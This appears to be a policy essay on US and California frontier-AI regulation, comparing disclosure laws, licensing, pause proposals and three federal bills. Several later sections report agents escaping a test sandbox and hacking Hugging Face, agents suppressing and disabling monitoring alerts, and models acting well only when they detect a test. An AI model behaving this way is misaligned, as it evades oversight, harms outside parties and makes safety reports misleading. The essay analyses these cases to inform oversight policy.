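Resilience is a system's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast it with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who might misuse them. Nuclear nonproliferation has been partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

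Advanced chips are a physical bottleneck for training the largest models, which weakens the contrast somewhat. But chip controls do little once someone has released a model for download. To prevent a model's capabilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict such releases, license developers and perhaps control what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm and bypasses normal lawmaking. They want a stronger justification as more of these conditions apply.

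Advocates of light rules cite encryption as their main precedent. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and sought a way to read private messages, arguing that the software would help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Software that finds security flaws automatically has a similar history. It has outperformed people for years and is free to download, yet defenders have gained a great deal from it, partly because they have better access to their own systems.

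These are cases that went well, and even the internet's early years included severe attacks before defences improved. The California Report draws a different lesson from the Morris worm, that officials acted too late. Much of the expense of those defences came from building them late.

Suppose a new hacking capability would cause $100 billion of damage if it spread today, and each month of work on hospitals' and utilities' defences would reduce that by $5 billion. A restriction that delays its spread by six months would prevent $30 billion of damage if the work goes on in the meantime, but without that work it only postpones the full $100 billion of damage. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluating models before release could give defenders useful time, but they want governments to use that time well.

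The measures they support are fairly specific:

- transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for independent safety researchers
- AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices
- rewards for people who report software flaws, extended beyond technology companies
- better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking of dangerous materials, which help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI

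Resilience also has support among people who care mainly about national competition. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) includes resilience in a strategy for keeping up with rivals, because damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of economies that rely on AI.

Resilience is harder to put into practice than a restriction because it needs thousands of organisations to act, while a restriction needs only a few developers to obey. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work and has not even acted on the measures that both sides support. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warned in *Load-Bearing* (December 2026) that American critical infrastructure was adopting AI faster than anyone could protect it against the risks. Resilience also assumes that society survives the initial harm,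 so it is a good response to a wave of cyberattacks but a poor one to a disaster from which nobody could recover.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that underlies this dispute. While a technology is new, society can still change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, customers and laws depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. The evidence dilemma is a version of this problem.

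Opponents of new rules emphasise how little is known about advanced AI. A legislature that writes rules now is guessing, as California did when it chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Supporters emphasise that technologies are hard to change once they are entrenched, and can point to the insecure internet. Both sides are partly right, because rules can become entrenched too. Colorado's quick retreat from its AI law suggests that rules are easier to change than technologies, but the weak federal warning on cigarettes shows that bad rules can do lasting damage.

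Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments should prepare for many AI scenarios instead of betting on one forecast. Advocates of disclosure say this reasoning favours their policy because it is the cheapest rule to reverse. If reporting costs developers $100 million a year and a legislature repeals the requirement after three years because nobody learned anything useful, the mistake has cost $300 million. An unnecessary ban could cost far more, since repeal would not bring back the products and research already lost.

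Critics answer that legislatures rarely repeal reporting duties, and the same useless rule costs $2 billion if it lasts twenty years. Reason Foundation worries that SB 53's quarterly risk summaries, which large developers must file even when nothing has changed, will become a formality. It also warns that disappointing reports could push legislators towards heavier regulation. Even if a legislature repeals a disclosure law, rivals will still know what a developer published under it.

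An expiry date deals with part of this objection, because the rule ends unless legislators renew it. The one in the Great American AI Act would have ended the disclosure duties after three years, even if they had proved useful. To keep them, a Congress that had struggled to pass any AI law would have had to pass another.

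## The case for binding limits

A developer can publish a plan to do almost nothing about catastrophic risk, follow it and still comply with California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made this complaint in November 2025, while arguing that the law would be a poor model for a federal one. ARI pointed out that a company may declare the risks unimportant and can drop a promise by publishing an updated policy. A company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

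Advocates of binding limits conclude that governments should decide how much safety is enough. They consider financial incentives insufficient because a developer may underestimate the danger or have too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Their proposals range from minimum safety standards to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### Minimum standards

The mildest proposals keep the published safety framework but let the government decide what it must achieve. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, would apply to developers that train models with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would explain how it tests for five dangers: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. It would also state in advance which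 test results would make it stop development or withhold a model. A regulator would regularly update the minimum requirements and could never reduce the required margin of safety.

Government examiners would check both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors might eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge whether the framework is adequate. To discourage lenient auditing, the regulator would run a fund through which developers pay their auditors, and would cap the share of an auditor's revenue that could come from one client.

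In an emergency, senior officials could also recall a model or halt its development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A recall works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

The whole regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. States could still set stricter rules, but a developer that met the federal standard would not have to prove compliance again to a state whose standard was equal or weaker.

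In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and partners including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate, citing recent incidents in which models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. The incidents show that developers' own safeguards can fail, but not that a government standard would have prevented the failures.

### Approval before release

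Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it. Proposals for licensing predate the disclosure laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, before opinion shifted towards published safety frameworks. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, was a partial step towards licensing. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

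According to ARI, the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier model releases on unspecified criteria by August 2026. Although the administration says it opposes robust regulation, it was therefore running something like a licensing system without published rules. Under such a system, developers cannot know what they have to prove, and the public cannot know whether the government is blocking the right models.

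Senate negotiators, including the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were discussing a statutory version by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require companies to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophe and would let the government block some releases. Companies could challenge those blocks in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

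### Three bills before Congress

The three federal bills of early December 2026 would all place their new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| **Who tests models** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
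| **Who can block a model** | The new regulator | The new regulator, which must approve each release | The Commerce Secretary |
| **Binding federal safety standards** | No | Approval required before release | Yes |
| **Stronger state laws** | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The FRONTIER Act changed the most as it developed. Obernolte and Trahan, who had written the Great American AI Act, introduced the July version, which had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). One sponsor, Erin Houchin, had warned in June against regulation that would make America fall behind China. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer's duties grew with its spending on AI over the previous 36 months, according to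 the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favored the July bill, the bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The override covered fewer subjects than the June draft's three-year ban on state regulation, but it had no end date. ARI warned, as Khan had of OpenAI's plan, that state oversight would end years before its replacement was ready. It also objected that developers would still decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. The Foundation for American Innovation, however, said the government would have the power to suspend a model's development or deployment, so the dispute seems to have been partly about whether the government could act before a release or only afterwards.

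Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. This removed a main objection of safety advocates, but also the uniform national rules that had attracted Republicans. Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the earlier version, is not formally on the new bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that Congress had already failed once by letting social media companies regulate themselves. He praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring every company to have them, because a voluntary scheme would miss companies that declined to join.

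The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally and before release. Testing before internal use matters because a model that helps to build its successor, or escapes its developer's control, can do harm before any customer sees it. The draft also contains civil penalties and liability rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. Jacobs, a California Democrat, says that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, puts more weight on clear rules and an outside check.

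Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in those 18 months, from 27 hours to about 860, or roughly five months of full-time work. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would grow about sixfold. Officials would therefore have to write the standards for models much more capable than any they had tested.

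### Limits on pace and automated research

Slower development would give regulators more time. ARI argues that regular reviews of safety standards work only if they can keep pace with AI progress. Automated AI research could make progress too fast for the reviews while also reducing the human oversight that might reveal the problem.

ARI itself proposes reporting requirements, under which developers would file confidential quarterly figures on how much of their research AI does and report any major change within four business days. They would also have to disclose the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person examines. If AI agents made 10,000 changes to a developer's code in a week and people examined 500, the share examined would be 5%. Whether 5% is enough depends on what the reviewers can do, so ARI would also ask whether they can stop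 a change before it takes effect and whether they have the time and information to judge it.

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set limits as well as collect figures. It could restrict how fast a developer's models improve or how many resources go into developing them, and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

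Each kind of limit has a weakness. Computing power is easy to measure, but a limit on it would gradually weaken as training methods improved, as would the limits in the proposed treaty. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger more directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, so they might break the limit by accident. Requiring human review doesn't depend on forecasting capabilities, but it removes much of the speed that makes automation attractive, and tired reviewers may approve whatever they see.

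Support for pacing has come from inside the industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. According to the Office of Congressman Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to use those methods. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a response to the statement, would likewise have CAISI track automated AI development without limiting it.

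On 7 December, California lawmakers proposed emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A state can act sooner than Congress, but developers might move the research elsewhere.

### A halt

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Their reasons ranged from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to human extinction.

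Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Sanders's September bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. He has since also called for a pause on advanced AI. An earlier Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, left more options open. Under its text on Congress.wiki, officials would test advanced systems and propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.

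There is some public support for these proposals. In a poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Someone who wants guardrails may still oppose a ban, but Hashim and colleagues mention another poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

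### When one outcome cannot be undone

The main argument for stopping before the evidence is complete is that some mistakes are permanent. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice, whether to develop a wilderness. A society that preserves the wilderness can still develop it later, but one that develops it may never get it back. If the society expects to learn more, preserving it has extra value because both choices stay open.

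Suppose that a new AI system would be worth 100 if it is safe, but has a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000. Building it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so a government that had to decide once and for all would allow it. Now suppose that it can wait a year, which reduces the benefit from 100 to 90, and use the time to test the system. The value of waiting depends on how much the tests reveal:

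| Situation | Build now | Wait and test |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss, tests always reveal danger | 45 | 85.5 |
| Permanent loss, tests reveal danger half the time | 45 | 60.5 |
| Permanent loss, tests reveal nothing | 45 | 35.5 |
| Reversible harm, tests always reveal danger | 94 | 85.5 |

In the last row, the developer can switch off a dangerous system after a loss of only 20. Building the system is then a way to learn whether it is dangerous while risking little, and waiting gives up a year of benefits. Irreversibility matters because it removes this chance to learn from a mistake.

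More generally, let *p* be the probability of danger, *q* the chance that the pause reveals it, *L* the permanent loss and *d* the loss from delay if the system is safe. If building now would otherwise be worthwhile and the tests give no false alarms, waiting is better when *pqL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*. In the example, waiting is better only if the pause has at least a 19% chance of revealing the danger.

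The same formula helps interpret the phrase "even at low probability." If the probability of danger fell from 5% to 1%, tests that worked half the time would no longer justify the pause unless the possible loss rose from 1,000 to 5,000. An advocate who accepts a low probability must therefore defend a large loss. Human extinction is the obvious candidate, but treating it as infinitely bad goes too far, because any technology with the slightest chance of causing it would have to wait forever.

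This reasoning supports a temporary stop in order to learn much more than it supports a permanent ban, since a ban that nobody can lift also closes off an option. The conditions in the October 2025 statement fit the argument better than Sanders's bill does, although Congress could repeal even a "permanent" statute. The argument also applies more strongly to downloadable models, which nobody can recall once released, than to models a regulator lets developers offer on their own servers, which can be withdrawn later.

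### What a halt could make permanent

Delay can do irreversible harm too. If advanced AI would find a cure for a disease two years sooner, a two-year halt would let people die whom the cure could have saved. In the example, tests that work half the time justify a pause only if the loss from pausing is below about 26, roughly a quarter of what the system is worth. Kapoor and Narayanan's view that institutions limit the speed of progress could weaken both the case against a halt and the case for one. If clinical trials are the bottleneck, a halt delays fewer cures, but AI's more dangerous effects on society may also arrive more slowly.

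How to weigh those lives depends partly on how much future people matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that if all possible future people matter equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. People who prioritize those alive today have more reason to value speed, because a cure that arrives in a century will not help them.

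A national halt may also let another country take the lead. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a foreign developer will build the same system during the pause, with the same danger to everyone. If tests work half the time, the pause then prevents an expected loss of 10 instead of 25, barely more than the 9.5 lost by pausing. This calculation excludes any lasting harm from the rival's new power, which could make pausing the worse choice. Foreign competition is also why Scher and colleagues seek a treaty.

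If a halt stops large training runs but not research into better methods, developers would get nine times as much from the same computation after two years, at the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite. When the halt ended, progress that regulators could have watched in stages might come all at once. Extending the halt to research would reduce this jump, but the government would have to monitor what scientists study, and that power may outlast the danger that justified it.

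### The evidence a licensing body needs

A licensing body has to judge whether a model is safe, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. In its commentary on OpenAI's proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the strength of a check before release depends on CAISI's capacity to carry it out, including enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The Institute also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

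Staff alone won't fix an unreliable test. Suppose developers submit 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, and the test catches 8 of those but also wrongly blocks 19 of the 190 safe ones. About 70% of the blocked models would be safe. With the values in the earlier example, the licence would still be worthwhile, preventing losses of 8,000 while forgoing benefits of 1,900. But if dangerous models recognised the test and behaved well during it, so that it caught only 2, the licence would prevent losses of 2,000, barely more than the benefits forgone.

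When tests are inconclusive, much depends on whether developers must prove that a model is safe or regulators must prove that it is dangerous. Under the first rule a regulator might approve nothing, which would make licensing in effect a ban, and under the second it might approve everything. Advocates reply that requiring proof can create evidence. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show that a new drug works before selling it, which gives them a reason to run trials. However, drug regulators can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not, while no such trial can show how a model will behave once it is capable enough to escape control.

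ARI would have developers commit to stopping points in advance and halt whenever they could not settle a dispute about whether a safeguard was adequate. This gives developers, who hold most of the evidence, a reason to produce it. ARI's emergency orders would instead put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to show a court that severe harm was present or imminent. If a model hid its intentions until it could act on them, the government might get that evidence too late.

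## Do disclosure laws show outsiders what they need to know?

Supporters of disclosure laws predict that officials, researchers and the public will learn of dangers early enough to act, and that developers will find it harder to break a promise unnoticed. Advocates of light rules expect the laws to produce routine paperwork. Advocates of binding limits worry more that a developer can describe a danger accurately and still carry on. So far there is little evidence to test these predictions. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the state's first yearly summary of reported incidents is not due until January 2027.

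### What California requires

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting both the original training and later adjustments. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. The text of the statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sends different information to different readers:

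| Information | Who provides it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Everyone, with redactions |
| Basic facts about each released model | All frontier developers | Everyone, with redactions |
| Summary of risk assessments for each released model | Large developers | Everyone, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from models used inside the company | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
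| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The same office, which gives the legislature and governor anonymised yearly totals |

The safety framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the developer treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law lets the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards, but a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so outsiders may not learn that it has weakened a commitment until a month after the change.

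Developers must publish a report on each model by the time they release it. Every frontier developer must state such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A model that stays inside the company needs no public report. Instead, the state receives a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. At the recent rate of progress measured by METR, the longest time horizon would grow by almost 80% between quarterly summaries.

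Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The public never sees the unredacted versions, but an investigator could later compare them with the published ones.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

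1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief needs to copy the model), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
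3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the fourth kind can give the state a warning before harm occurs. This is a serious limitation in a law meant mainly to produce evidence early.

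Employees can also pass on information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed the group of protected staff. An engineer outside this group who finds an alarming test result can still rely on an older California law, but that law may not protect them if the developer has broken no rule. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

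Only the Attorney General can enforce the reporting duties, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of that revenue, and it is a smaller share for the leading companies. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

### How New York, Illinois and Europe differ

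The think tank CSIS compared nine sets of rules, proposals and voluntary commitments for frontier models and found four common duties. Developers write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted or summarised version, assess the risks and take steps to reduce them. The rules differ in who checks the developer's account and who gets to read it:

| | Full safety framework goes to | Outside assessment | Whistleblower protection | Status |
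|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | The public, with redactions | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | The public, with redactions | Optional | None in the act itself | Starts in January 2027 |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | The public, with redactions | Compulsory audit | Yes | Approved by legislators in 2026 |
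| **European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice** | The regulator, with a public summary where needed | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Yes | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |

California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, and New York's dropped the same requirement from their bill after fierce opposition. Both laws therefore depend largely on developers' own accounts. Illinois kept the requirement, but it is too new to have a track record.

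New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The European deadlines depend on the kind of harm, and the shortest is two days. Europe's AI Act covers more models, because its stricter duties start at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. All the current US laws and bills that CSIS examined define catastrophe by large numbers of casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The European rules also cover disrupted infrastructure, rights violations and environmental harm, so a developer may have to report an incident in Europe that no American state would require it to report.

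The voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply with the Act. The Commission receives the fullest versions of their safety documents in confidence, so outsiders can judge the European system mainly by what the Commission decides to publish. A regulator could therefore become well informed while the public learns little. That may be acceptable if the regulator acts on what it knows, and confidentiality keeps the details of safeguards from rivals. But independent researchers could not check the regulator's judgement.

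The penalties also differ. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

### An attack below the reporting threshold

The most important test of SB 53 so far came in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's lawyers say about 700 agents were involved and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

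The state concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That is unsurprising given the law's definition, since none of the published accounts mentions a death, an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but the fourth category also requires deception of the developer and evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents from a leading developer can therefore break into another company without triggering the law's main incident-reporting duty.

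Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier and stricter SB 1047. OpenAI also wants a stronger law. In August it asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Bommasani and colleagues had advised starting with a narrow definition of reportable events, so that trivial reports would not bury serious ones. The attack shows the drawback of that advice, at least with a definition as narrow as SB 53's.

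The public did find out what had happened. OpenAI published a longer account on 26 August, and Hugging Face did its own investigation of the break-in. But Hugging Face was an outside victim with its own records, which would have made the attack hard to keep secret. When agents misbehave only on a developer's own computers, outsiders may not notice.

The state's complaint provides some evidence about those less visible cases. As Xinhua summarises it, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of those incidents, about a third, public. The complaint gives one side of a dispute, and many of the incidents may be trivial. OpenAI may also have reported some of the unpublished ones to the state in confidence. Still, this is the best available comparison between what a developer knew and what it told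 the public, and the larger figure came from an investigation rather than from SB 53's reporting duties.

A faster reporting deadline, such as New York's 72 hours, would not have stopped the attack, which lasted 60 hours. Incident reports are mainly useful to other developers, who can check their own test environments, and to legislators deciding what to require next. California keeps its incident reports confidential, though it may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't require the state to warn other companies.

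### Checking promises and going to court

Published frameworks have given outsiders something to check. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and that the Midas Project said OpenAI had not done so. The accusation may be wrong, but the group could make it without access to the company by comparing OpenAI's commitments with the public record, as the law's supporters had hoped. This method works best for finding missing documents, and the Midas Project could not have used it to find an inaccurate result.

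The state has powers that a watchdog lacks. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Fifteen states also demanded transparency from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

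Bonta sued on 16 November. The main claims Xinhua reports rest on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and its account doesn't mention SB 53. Each defendant would pay only $2,500 for each proven violation of the unfair competition law, but the state also wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from them. SB 53 offers the state only a civil penalty, which may partly explain why it relied on other laws.

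*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's public promises about safety deceptive and says nobody knows the full extent of the problem because of the company's "lack of transparency". OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, and that since the attack it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The lawsuit partly supports the case for disclosure, because a public promise gave the state something to test against internal evidence, but the state could get that evidence only after an attack and with a subpoena.

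Bonta also cites information from OpenAI, which reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This looks closer to SB 53's fourth category than the attack does, though it would still count only if the agents had used deception and the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The developer is the first to judge both conditions, and if it decides that an event doesn't qualify, the state may never have a chance to disagree.

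It is harder to say whether the law has improved what developers publish. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The existence of a framework in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law has worked. A better test would compare frameworks from before and after January 2026 and count how many thresholds and commitments had become specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had kept to them.

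### What the transparency scores measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, scores companies on 100 aspects of openness, from how they build a model to how people use it. In the first edition, the highest scores among the ten companies ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average rose by 21 points to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

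The fall is real for some companies, but its size is uncertain. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria, adding questions on how developers acquire data and monitor use, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. These changes would have moved the average even if the previously scored companies had kept publishing the same information. The new companies can't explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* describes that drop as a decrease in the company's transparency, though the new criteria may account for part of it.

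Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports for the 2025 edition. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the research team wrote the other six, including Anthropic's. A company that takes part may point the team to material it would otherwise miss, so the scores partly reflect whether a company cooperated.

Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computation they used, and what happens after release. On questions about how they built their models, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points on average as the other nine, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers may be asking for this information, which would mean buyers can obtain disclosure without a law. But four companies are too few to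 rule out other explanations.

None of these scores reflect the effects of SB 53, because the index appeared in December 2025, a month before the law took effect. It scored models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The next edition will be a more informative test of the law but still an imperfect one, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their training data or how much computation they used. A developer could obey the law fully and score badly on those questions. It could also score well by answering many questions about its data and users while disclosing little about loss of control.

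### Choices that California still has to make

Much of the law's value depends on details that its text leaves open. In their November report for Carnegie, Singer, Bateman and colleagues single out which companies the state covers, how detailed it expects safety frameworks to be, and how it sorts information about incidents. They expect early choices to shape how California manages AI risk for years. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI.

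Each year, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to which companies the law covers. Besides keeping the computation threshold up to date, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Developers could not tell in advance if the definition were based on test results.

More detailed frameworks would be easier to compare. If one developer promises "appropriate" safeguards and another promises that two independent teams will try to defeat its safeguards before release, outsiders can check only the second promise. But the more detail the state expects, the more a framework resembles a fixed list of requirements, and Amodei has criticised such lists for taking up effort on matters of little importance. A compromise would let each developer choose its measures but require it to state what evidence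 would show that each one had failed.

Sorting incident reports requires staff who can tell a serious warning from a harmless malfunction. Suppose developers send the state 500 reports a year, of which ten are serious, and an analyst needs two days for each report. The work would take 1,000 days, enough to occupy four or five people full time. With only one analyst, a serious report would often wait many months, and the law sets no deadline for the state's review. Assessing every report briefly and then fully reviewing only the most worrying would take less time but would miss some dangers.

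Singer, Bateman and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step. They want California to improve its ability to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own research. Automated research is hard to address through disclosure because most of it would take place inside companies, where the law requires only confidential summaries.

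### When an accurate report misleads

Better rules cannot make a developer disclose what it has not discovered, and discovery is becoming harder. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In pre-release tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

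Models also often recognise that they may be under test. Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 test tasks. The model identifies 800 of them as possible tests and behaves well in each, but misbehaves in ten of the other 200. The developer could truthfully report a failure rate of 1% without breaking SB 53. But the rate would be 5% in ordinary use, where nothing suggests a test, so readers of the report would underestimate the problem.

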